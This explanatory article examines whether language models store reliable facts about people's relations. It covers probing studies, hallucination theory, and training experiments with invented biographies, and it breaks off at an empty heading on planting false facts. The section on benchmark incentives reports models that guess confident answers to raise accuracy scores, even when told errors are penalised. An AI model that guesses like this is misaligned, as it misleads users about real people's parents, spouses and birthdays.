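# Whether language models acquire reliable relational facts about people from training text

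## What a relational fact is, and what it would take to know one

A relational fact is a claim that links a person to another person or thing by a named relation, such as "Ann's mother is Beth". Many people now ask large language models for such facts, such as who a politician's parents are, whom an actor married, or who wrote a paper with whom. Whatever a model holds about Ann comes from its training text, and researchers disagree over how much of that is stored fact and how much is fluent guesswork. The dispute concerns closed-book answers, which a model gives from its weights alone, without a web search or supplied documents.

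### How facts could end up in the weights

The weights are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what a model produces. They are set mostly by repeating one exercise over an enormous body of text. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 if the model gave that token a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave it 50%.

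Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". General familiarity with English is enough to predict a name after "is", but only a link between this title and this writer makes "Virginia" close to certain. Training that lowers the loss therefore tends to leave some trace of the link in the weights. The textbook also lists "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men. Facts and habits of phrasing both improve prediction and lower the loss in the same way, so we cannot tell what a model has learned from the training method alone.

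Developers later train most models on questions paired with suitable responses, but a model still answers by continuing a text. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it may give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". It produces a continuation by the same steps whether or not its weights contain the fact.

### Triples, and one small family

Databases commonly store a relational fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). Much can follow from a few triples about a family. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth, Beth is also the mother of Dan, Beth's husband is Carl, and Beth's mother is Edith.

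| Triples | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| (Beth, spouse, Carl) | (Carl, spouse, Beth) | Carl is Ann's father |
| (Ann, mother, Beth) | (Beth, child, Ann) | Ann is Beth's only child |
| (Ann, mother, Beth), (Dan, mother, Beth) | Ann and Dan are siblings or half-siblings | Ann and Dan have the same father |
| (Ann, mother, Beth), (Beth, mother, Edith) | Edith is Ann's grandmother | Some text names Ann and Edith together |

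Spouse is a symmetric relation, meaning that if one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true. Parent and child are inverse relations, but reversing them may give more than one answer. Ann has one mother, Beth, but Beth may have another child, Dan, as well as Ann. If the source text reads "Ann's mother is Beth", then "Who is Ann's mother?" is a direct question, because its answer, Beth, comes second in the text. "Whose mother is Beth?" is a reverse question, because its answer, Ann, comes first. "Who is the mother of Ann's mother?" is a two-hop question. Answering it requires combining two stored facts, that Ann's mother is Beth and who Beth's mother is, even though Beth's name doesn't appear in the question.

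It does not follow from the example that Carl is Ann's father, because Beth may have remarried. But a mother's husband is often the father, so a model that wrote what is typical of families would often be right.

### Two readings of a fluent biography

A single correct, well-written paragraph about Ann's life is not enough to show whether the model that produced it has domain mastery or is only recombining text. Domain mastery is command of a set of facts that holds up when they are reworded, reversed or combined, and when the cases are rare. In recombination, the model produces plausible text from frequent phrases and patterns without a stored fact about Ann.

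Petroni and colleagues made the classic case that language models store facts. They turned triples of subject, relation and object into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. The strongest model they tested was BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia and books. Its top answer was right for 16.1% of birthplaces. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored 13.8%, even though the researchers gave it sentences that state the facts and helped it match up the names. Over 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of triples, BERT-large scored 32.3%. They argued that such scores are a lower bound, because another wording might elicit a fact that theirs missed. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) gave that argument some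 support. "Who does Neuer play for?" could mean his club or his national team, so they put ten worked examples of the same relation before each question, and BERT-large's score on the 41 relations rose to 44.8%.

The same data also give reasons for doubt. A guesser that always gives the most common answers for a relation would score up to 22.0% on the 41 relations. On one-to-one relations, such as capital-of, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the guesser 1.8%, so it is hard to deny that the model's weights held specific information. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the guesser 22.0%. BERT-large also did better when the answer was a frequent word in its training text, but no better when the subject was frequent, which is odd for a model that has learned about the subjects. Its five leading candidates for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were Rome, Florence, Naples,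 Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct and was tied with Rome, but anyone could have guessed these cities from his name. Information in a name about likely nationality, language, sex or religion is called a name cue. Adolphs and colleagues suspected that name cues accounted for many of the correct birthplaces. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists guessable names among several objections that followed the 2019 work, along with bias from the form of the prompt. Petroni and colleagues had already warned that BERT might only have learned which words occur together. Their test also accepted only single-token answers, which excludes most people's full names, so it could check a person's city or profession more easily than who their mother was.

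Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave recombination its best-known statement in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that languages pair form with meaning, but training text supplies only form. Human readers supply the coherence themselves, because they look for a speaker's intention in anything fluent. On this account, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, without reference to meaning. One of their examples is a long answer by GPT-3 about Dmitry Utkin, whom it names as leader of the Russian mercenary Wagner group. The answer gives him a year of birth, a seat in parliament and several military commands, but readers can't tell from the text which of these details GPT-3 had stored and which it made up.

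For relational facts, the argument from meaning proves less than it may seem to. A paper register of births understands nothing, but it still records who is whose mother. Bender and colleagues mention in passing that users can query models for information memorised from training text. Their claim that models assemble text "haphazardly" matters more here. If a model builds sentences from whatever usually goes together, then a right answer about an obscure woman's mother is luck, which is a testable claim. Bender has kept to something like this position. The Student Life's report *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her in a later lecture as calling correct output "just by chance".

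Both works predate current models, which are far larger than BERT, are trained to answer questions, and often generate thinking, text in which they work through a problem, before they answer. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on a discussion forum, grants that the 2021 case was reasonable for the models of its day but objects to how people have used the slogan since.

Both readings can also be true of the same model. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a simplified learner that has to both learn a rule and memorize facts. Each training example is a list of random numbers *x* with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a fixed rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*. With probability ε the label is a coin toss, which represents an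 isolated fact that no rule predicts. Nothing in the training data marks which labels are facts, so they look the same as errors that depart from the rule with probability ε/2. The researchers then test the learner on new examples of the rule and on the coin-toss labels from training.

A learner with enough spare capacity can do well at both the rule and the facts, though a setting that helps it learn the rule better may leave it with fewer of the facts. Farné and colleagues do not offer this as a model of real language, but the division applies fairly naturally to information about people. A model can use a rule to infer a likely nationality from a name, but it mostly has to memorise who someone's mother is.

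### What counts as knowing

Filling one gap correctly is a weak test of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would require of a language model. One defines knowledge as true belief, where "belief" means high confidence in a claim compared with its rivals. It also requires the model to have high confidence in everything that follows from the claim and in nothing that contradicts it. Under this definition, a model confident that Ann's mother is Beth would not know this unless it was also confident that Ann is one of Beth's children. In a small trial, Llama-3-8B failed to meet this definition because it affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. It did meet a pragmatic definition, which requires only that the model probably gets the relevant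 consequences right.

Other definitions of knowledge are meant to exclude lucky guesses. One requires a justification, which for a model might be a training document that plainly states the claim. Another requires that the answer come from a process aimed at the truth. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with this second definition. When asked whether language models know anything in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Some of that disagreement is about what "know" means, so it helps to ask what a model can do with a fact.

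### Tests that could tell the readings apart

The simplest test is rewording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define consistency as behaviour that doesn't change when the same meaning is worded differently, and they wrote 328 paraphrases for 38 relations to measure it. If a model completes "Ann's mother is" with Beth but "The woman who gave birth to Ann is" with someone else, it may have learned a phrase more than a fact. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), which is not the 2019 paper with nearly the same title, describes a stricter version. A model first memorises statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", and is then asked where he is from. The experiment adds 100,000 control statements about places of death to guard against the model merely associating names with places.

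When a model fails a reworded question, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the new wording may be ambiguous or the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between encoding (the fact is present in the weights), recall (the model produces the fact in answer to varied questions), and recognition (the model picks the right answer from a list).

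Reversing a question is a harder test than rewording it. A model that has (Ann, mother, Beth) as a usable fact should be able to name Ann or Dan when asked whose mother Beth is. There is no reason to expect this of a model that has only learned how a sentence about Ann tends to continue, and models do struggle more with reverse questions than with direct ones. A question that requires combining facts is a harder test still. If no training document mentions Ann and Edith together, correctly naming Edith as Ann's grandmother suggests that the model joined two facts, unless a shared surname or similar hint gave the answer away.

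Famous people are poor test cases. Training text repeats a film star's marriages so often that a model could give the same answer from a stored fact or from an often-repeated phrase. The long tail, meaning the many people and facts that each appear rarely in training text, offers no such phrases, so success there would be strong evidence that the model stores facts, while failure would show only that its mastery of them has limits.

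Models can also be tested on invented people, about whom there are no facts to learn. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, combined first, middle and last names at random, checked by hand that the resulting people had no presence online, and asked models questions such as "Who is [person]'s mom?". Any name a model gives must come from patterns, so the replies show what its guesses look like.

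The remaining test, when researchers have access to the model's training text, is to search it for the answer. A correct answer that appears in no document must come from inference or a guess, while one that appears only on a single obscure page is a good candidate for a stored fact.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

A model that answers questions about people may be called reliable because its answers are usually true, because it gives the same answer however a question is worded, or because it admits when it doesn't know. Zheng and colleagues measured versions of all three. Their truth score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model with 60% right, 10% wrong and 30% declined scores 0.50, while one with 65% right and 35% wrong scores 0.30. The second model gets more questions right, but ranking it lower seems correct for someone whose parentage the model is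 asked about.

The researchers measured stability by asking a model 20 multiple-choice questions that included its own earlier answer among the options. They wanted true answers to be stable but preferred wrong ones to vary, because a model that names the wrong mother every time will mislead a user who repeats the question as a check. Among the 26 models they studied, all from 2024 or earlier, those that were steadier when right also tended to be steadier when wrong, with a correlation of 0.78 in the main setting. In that setting, models that did better on questions the training text could answer did not reliably admit ignorance more often on questions it could not, so evidence for one kind of reliability is weak evidence for another.

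Whether a stored fact is true also depends on the source. Suppose a news site confuses Ann's mother, Beth, with Beth's sister Fay, and other sites copy the error. A model could encode "Ann's mother is Fay", recall it in any wording, reverse it, and combine it with other facts, and so pass every test of storage. The answer "Fay" would still be a hallucination, in the plain sense of a false statement that a model presents as fact, even though the model had reproduced its training text correctly. Unreliable sources are common enough in training data. Bender and colleagues cite an analysis that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data.

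## What theory predicts about rarely mentioned people

A model can make false statements about people even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Their explanation extends a proof in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never read. The theory estimates how often a question will concern such a birthday, and shows why pretraining (learning to predict the next token in a large body of text) leads a model to answer anyway.

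### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a corpus, but the facts that appear exactly once give an estimate. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A statement picked at random from the corpus is new to the rest of the corpus only if it appears once. If 20% of statements appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source should also be new.

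Facts that appear only once in the training text are probably common for people outside public life. Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and town meeting notes as examples. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which leaves more facts with a single mention.

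### The theorem

In the 2025 version, the training text consists of *N* questions with responses. Each question has one right answer, which is a random choice from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions. The text either gives the right answer or says "I don't know", and there is only one way to write each answer. New questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Then, for any training method, with probability at least 99%:

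error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The once-seen share is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to generated text. The pieces of information that a calibrated model produces with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in real text. Suppose the training text never gives Ann's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Accurate text would always give the one correct date, so the average frequency across the 365 dates is 1/365, the same as the model's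 probability for each. The model is perfectly calibrated even though 364 out of 365 of its statements about Ann's birthday are false.

The 2025 theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, measured by δ. For all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W*, taken together, δ is the gap between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the text's source. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because if the model produced these responses too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower the loss. Declining to answer raises the loss when the text always gives a date. On an unseen birthday, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. A model that says "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5.

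The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*W*. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from the correction terms, a model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when classifying statements. No classifier can do better than chance on unseen birthdays, because nothing in training depended on them. Its error rate there is one half, so the model's error rate when generating those birthdays is near 100%.

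### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A user then asks a pretrained model 1,000 new birthday questions.

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many questions concern birthdays missing from the corpus | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%, so 200 questions | Statements and questions are independent draws from one unchanging source |
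| Find the chance of guessing a missing birthday | 1 in 365 | Birthdays are random, and no other fact gives them away |
| Count how many of the 200 the model answers | All 200 | The model is calibrated, and the corpus never says "I don't know" |
| Count the errors | 200 × 364/365, or about 199 | The three above; errors in the corpus would probably add more |

The resulting error rate of about 20% is an estimate, and the theorem guarantees less. With 1,000 statements, the allowance for chance variation is 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same once-seen share, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the once-seen share.

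The 1,000 must be the number of statements, not people. If it were the number of people, the other 800 birthdays would each appear at least twice, so the corpus would contain at least 1,800 statements and the share seen once would be at most about 11%. If those 800 birthdays appeared five times each, the share would be under 5%.

All 199 errors concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. The 200 birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many questions will be about such people, and the near-optimal model in the proof memorises every birthday that appears in the corpus, even once. Summaries of the theory tend to blur the difference between one mention and none. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a fact such as the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 "must be learned through repetition". In *Evaluating large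 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that facts without repeated support "yield unavoidable errors". Real networks may well need repetition, but the theorem does not show this, and testing it requires experiments that vary how often a fact appears in the training text.

### Which relations are arbitrary

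Who someone's mother is, or whom someone married, is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday. If the training text never names Ann's mother, little else in it distinguishes Beth from thousands of other women. Such questions also have far more than 364 wrong answers, so the term 2/*W* is close to zero. But the yes-or-no question "Is Beth Ann's mother?" has only one wrong answer, which makes the term 2 and the bound uninformative.

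Other relations follow from stored facts. For example, if Ann and Dan have the same mother, they are at least half-siblings. Kalai and Vempala call facts that follow from rules systematic, and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. This does not establish whether real models draw such inferences.

Many relations are partly predictable. A child often has the father's surname, so knowing the child's name narrows down the father's without determining it. Two people with the same employer may be colleagues, and two researchers who both publish with the head of a small laboratory have quite possibly written a paper together. Kalai and Vempala allow for some such predictability. Their standard example of an arbitrary fact is what somebody ate for lunch, where and when, and they note that a model could learn the habits of "predictable eaters". Their bound weakens as the most likely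 unseen fact becomes more likely relative to the average unseen fact.

If hints of this kind made half of a model's guesses right, the model would make about 100 errors on the 200 missing facts in the example instead of 199, but it would still have no stored fact about any of those people. An error rate below the once-seen share may therefore mean only that the relation is easy to guess.

The theory also doesn't explain why models invent references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors, publishers and indexes all advertise publications, so few should appear only once in the training text, and the bound predicts few errors about who wrote what. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, none gave the right title or year, and two named the wrong university. Kalai and colleagues suggest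 that in such cases the network is poor at storing facts it has seen. The errors would then depend on how much a model can hold, which researchers have measured separately.

### Declining to answer

Despite the title of the 2023 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a model can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and the 2025 paper limits the claim to base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. If the training text always gives a date, a model that always declines has δ = 1, and the bound does not imply that it hallucinates.

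Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model would copy how often people decline a given question, but their ignorance is unrelated to gaps in the model's training text. If writers declined 10% of the time, the near-optimal model in the proof would decline 10% of questions about birthdays missing from its training text and guess the rest.

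Post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give suitable answers, can make the model poorly calibrated. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting errors in the chatbots most people use. Poor calibration, which means a large δ, removes the guarantee of errors, but the model can still guess freely and make them.

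In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated a model by moving probability towards facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) proved that, within the 2023 framework, giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination altogether. Any model that gives some probability to statements absent from its training text will almost certainly give some of it to false ones, so only a model that never produces a new statement can be sure to avoid hallucination. A model that spreads this probability widely puts most of it on falsehoods, because they far outnumber facts, and one that concentrates it on a few statements has no way to pick the true ones.

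This severe result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is wrong for many relational facts. If a model trained on "Ann's mother is Beth" then wrote "Ann is Beth's child", the statement would be both new and true. Das and Srivastava also tested small word-sequence models on customer reviews, and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, so the test provides little evidence about factual accuracy.

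### The incentive to guess

Even if models can learn to decline, they still guess after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

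They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right about Ann's mother would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. The truth score of Zheng and colleagues, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point.

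In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule stated, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. Evidently, it had mostly been declining questions it could not answer correctly.

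Four larger models from 2025 then answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the method raised all four models' scores. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

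These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing, and that models guess too much even when told that wrong answers are penalized. They don't show how much of the guessing comes from developers trying to raise those scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate in these results, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to maximize accuracy.

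### From an average to a named person

The bound applies to the average error rate over questions, weighted by how often each question comes up. In the worked example, an ideal pretrained model would correctly answer every question about a birthday in its corpus and get almost all the others wrong. Its overall error rate would be 20%, but its rate for any one person would be either zero or nearly 100%. If half of users' questions were about missing birthdays, the same model would get about half of their questions wrong. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the corpus doesn't show whether a particular person's birthday is missing.

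## Training experiments with invented people

When a trained model correctly names someone's employer, researchers can rarely tell how it did so. Its training text may have included a biography of the person or the exact question and answer, or the employer may have been easy to guess from the name. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing the people. They write the biographies themselves, so they know every fact in them, and they choose the facts at random, so a model can't guess them from a name. They also control how often each person appears in the training text, which lets them test whether real networks need repetition to learn a fact.

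### The biographies and the test

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built a dataset of invented people that later researchers have adapted. It contains 100,000 people with unique full names, and gives each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The first five are drawn independently at random, for example from 300 universities and 263 employers. The city of work is where the employer has its headquarters. A program turns these details into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger "had a professional role at Meta Platforms" in one version of her biography and "developed her career" there in another.

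Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned each model by continuing its training on a smaller set of text, which consisted of questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the model by asking the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on questions about them, so it had to get its answers from the biographies or guess. A guess would be right about 0.4% of the time for employers and somewhat more often for cities of work, because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York.

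### Memorised text without usable facts

Models trained on one biography per person learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, however, they answered only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies and which the models got right 33% of the time. The average for the other five details works out to about 5%. A model with 682 million weights did no better, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

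Changing the text made far more difference than changing the model:

| What the model read about each person | Held-out questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the details in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, with the details in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in the same words but different orders | 70% |
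| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li say the difference depends on what the model links each detail to. If every biography gives details in the same order, a model can predict Anya's employer from all the words before it. It can learn that the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. This lowers the training loss as much as linking Anya to Meta would, but it doesn't help the model answer a question that gives only her name. Once the wording and order vary, only her name always comes before her employer, so the model learns to link her name to her employer.

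The researchers tested this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. When a model trained on one biography per person had read a person's name but none of the details, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. For a model trained on five varied biographies per person, the figure was close to 100%. Another model was trained on biographies in which the birth date always came before the birth city, while the order of the other details varied. It predicted the birth city much better after reading the birth date, although the two are unrelated. The model had learned a false regularity from the order of the details, as expected under this explanation.

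The same explanation may apply to the early tests of BERT, which learned by filling in masked words. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model of that type on the invented biographies and found that it could recall birth dates and majors but did poorly on the other details, even when the text was varied. It tended to link a masked word to nearby words rather than to the person, for example linking "Bellevue" to the state of Washington. BERT-large's weak results on birthplaces may therefore be partly due to how it was trained, and may be less relevant to models that predict the next token.

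### What this means for someone with one biography

Two further experiments make the 9.7% figure less discouraging for people with only one page about them on the web. In one, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the model still had just one biography of each. Varied text about some people evidently teaches a model to link details to names in general. Adding ordinary Wikipedia and book text instead didn't help, so the extra text has to be similar in form.

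In the other experiment, the training text included questions about half of the people from the start. With one biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that training set, a much higher share than in real training text. Allen-Zhu and Li note that StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, supplied 2% of the training text for Llama, Meta's family of models.

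When each person had only one biography, the models read the same wording hundreds of times. A real person's only page may appear in training just once or twice. The experiment shows that repeating a single text may not produce a usable fact, but it didn't test how well a model learns from a text it has rarely seen.

### How much a model can hold

Another possible limit is how much the weights can hold. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no choice. Picking one of 263 employers takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits, and picking one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16. By the same arithmetic, picking someone's mother out of 100,000 known people would take about 17.

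Researchers trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight), while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

Lack of capacity does not explain the failure with one biography per person. One person's details take about 47 bits, and the details and names of all 100,000 people take about 6 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, storing them would take about 6 million parameters, and the smallest model in the 2023 experiments had 124 million.

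At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher capacity estimate from Morris and colleagues, about 3.6 bits per parameter. However, it also cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is more than a hundred times as many parameters as in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, and the differences between the facts in Wikidata and Wikipedia hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

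Capacity also depends on what else is in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of junk text to one part of useful text, models stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times in training. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, the loss was a factor of 1.3. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss for the rarer facts from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, which suggests that a model can learn which sources are dense in facts without being told.

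### Invented people in ordinary web text

Biographies of private people make up a tiny part of real training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) comes closer to this situation by mixing invented biographies with web text. The paper reports that, with a fixed mixture, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until models passed a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%. Accuracy jumped similarly when the share of biographies increased. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped, even though it repeated each biography more often. A small model may therefore learn almost nothing about a group of people even if a somewhat larger model trained on the same text learns about them fairly well.

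In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale, training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted biographies, book passages and other material into this text, choosing at random how often each item would appear, from never to 256 times. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition on memorisation from the effect of a sentence's simplicity, which is hard to do with ordinary training text.

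Training experiments found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorises a password that appears once in a small corpus better than one that appears once in a large corpus. Likewise, ten mentions of Ann's mother will have less effect in a larger corpus. A model can also forget text that appears early in training and never again. No fixed number of mentions is enough for real networks, which fall short of the ideal model in Kalai and colleagues' proof.

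Wei and colleagues chose names to suit each person's nationality, to make these biographies more plausible. A model could therefore get some nationalities right from the name alone. The independent draws in the 2023 dataset rule this out.

### When facts arrive during training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it trained on invented biographies. They tested it on wordings it had not yet seen for each person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest possible loss for a model that has learned how common each city or employer is but nothing about any individual.

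The model reached this baseline quickly and stayed there for a long time. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset, possibly because a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the details belong to that person. During the plateau, the model could already write a biography with typical details in the right places. In this setting at least, fluent biographies reflected pure recombination at first and stored facts about individuals later in the same training run.

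Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the time a model needs to build an internal pathway from a person's name to the answer. In support, they found that an untrained model learned without a plateau when given the attention patterns of a fully trained one. These patterns determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step.

#### Famous and obscure people

Real text mentions a few people often and most people rarely. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others. A moderate imbalance shortened the plateau, presumably because the model could build its pathway from the frequently mentioned people and then use it for everyone. But after the plateau the model learned about the rarely mentioned people more slowly, and too much imbalance made it overfit to the frequently mentioned ones. It did best when it trained on a small group first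 and on everyone later. These results partly explain why celebrities helped in the 2023 experiments.

Including famous people in the training data helps a model develop the ability to recall facts, but each obscure person must still be mentioned often enough. When the amount of training is fixed, more text about celebrities leaves less room for text about everyone else.

#### Confident answers about strangers

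Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who did not appear in its training text. Ideally, the model would stay at the no-knowledge baseline for these people, giving each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is. The model roughly did this during the plateau, but as soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident, wrong details about people it had not been trained on.

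Kalai and Vempala's theory does not apply to this overconfidence, because it concerns people from the same source as the training text, and these strangers came from outside that source. On average, the model was still less confident about strangers than about people in its training text, so its confidence partly indicates whether a person appeared there. The difference is clear across a group, but confidence may be a poor guide to whether the text included any one person.

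#### Adding people later

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on biographies of new people, as developers might do to fill gaps in its knowledge. The model's performance on the people in its original training data collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on the original people did not cause this damage.

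The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the model seems to have lost the stored facts but kept the pathway for recalling them. A much simpler network without attention showed the same behaviour on a toy task. This suggests that the new associations overwrite old ones in the layers that hold facts, which may be why developers seldom rely on fine-tuning to add knowledge.

### Planting false facts

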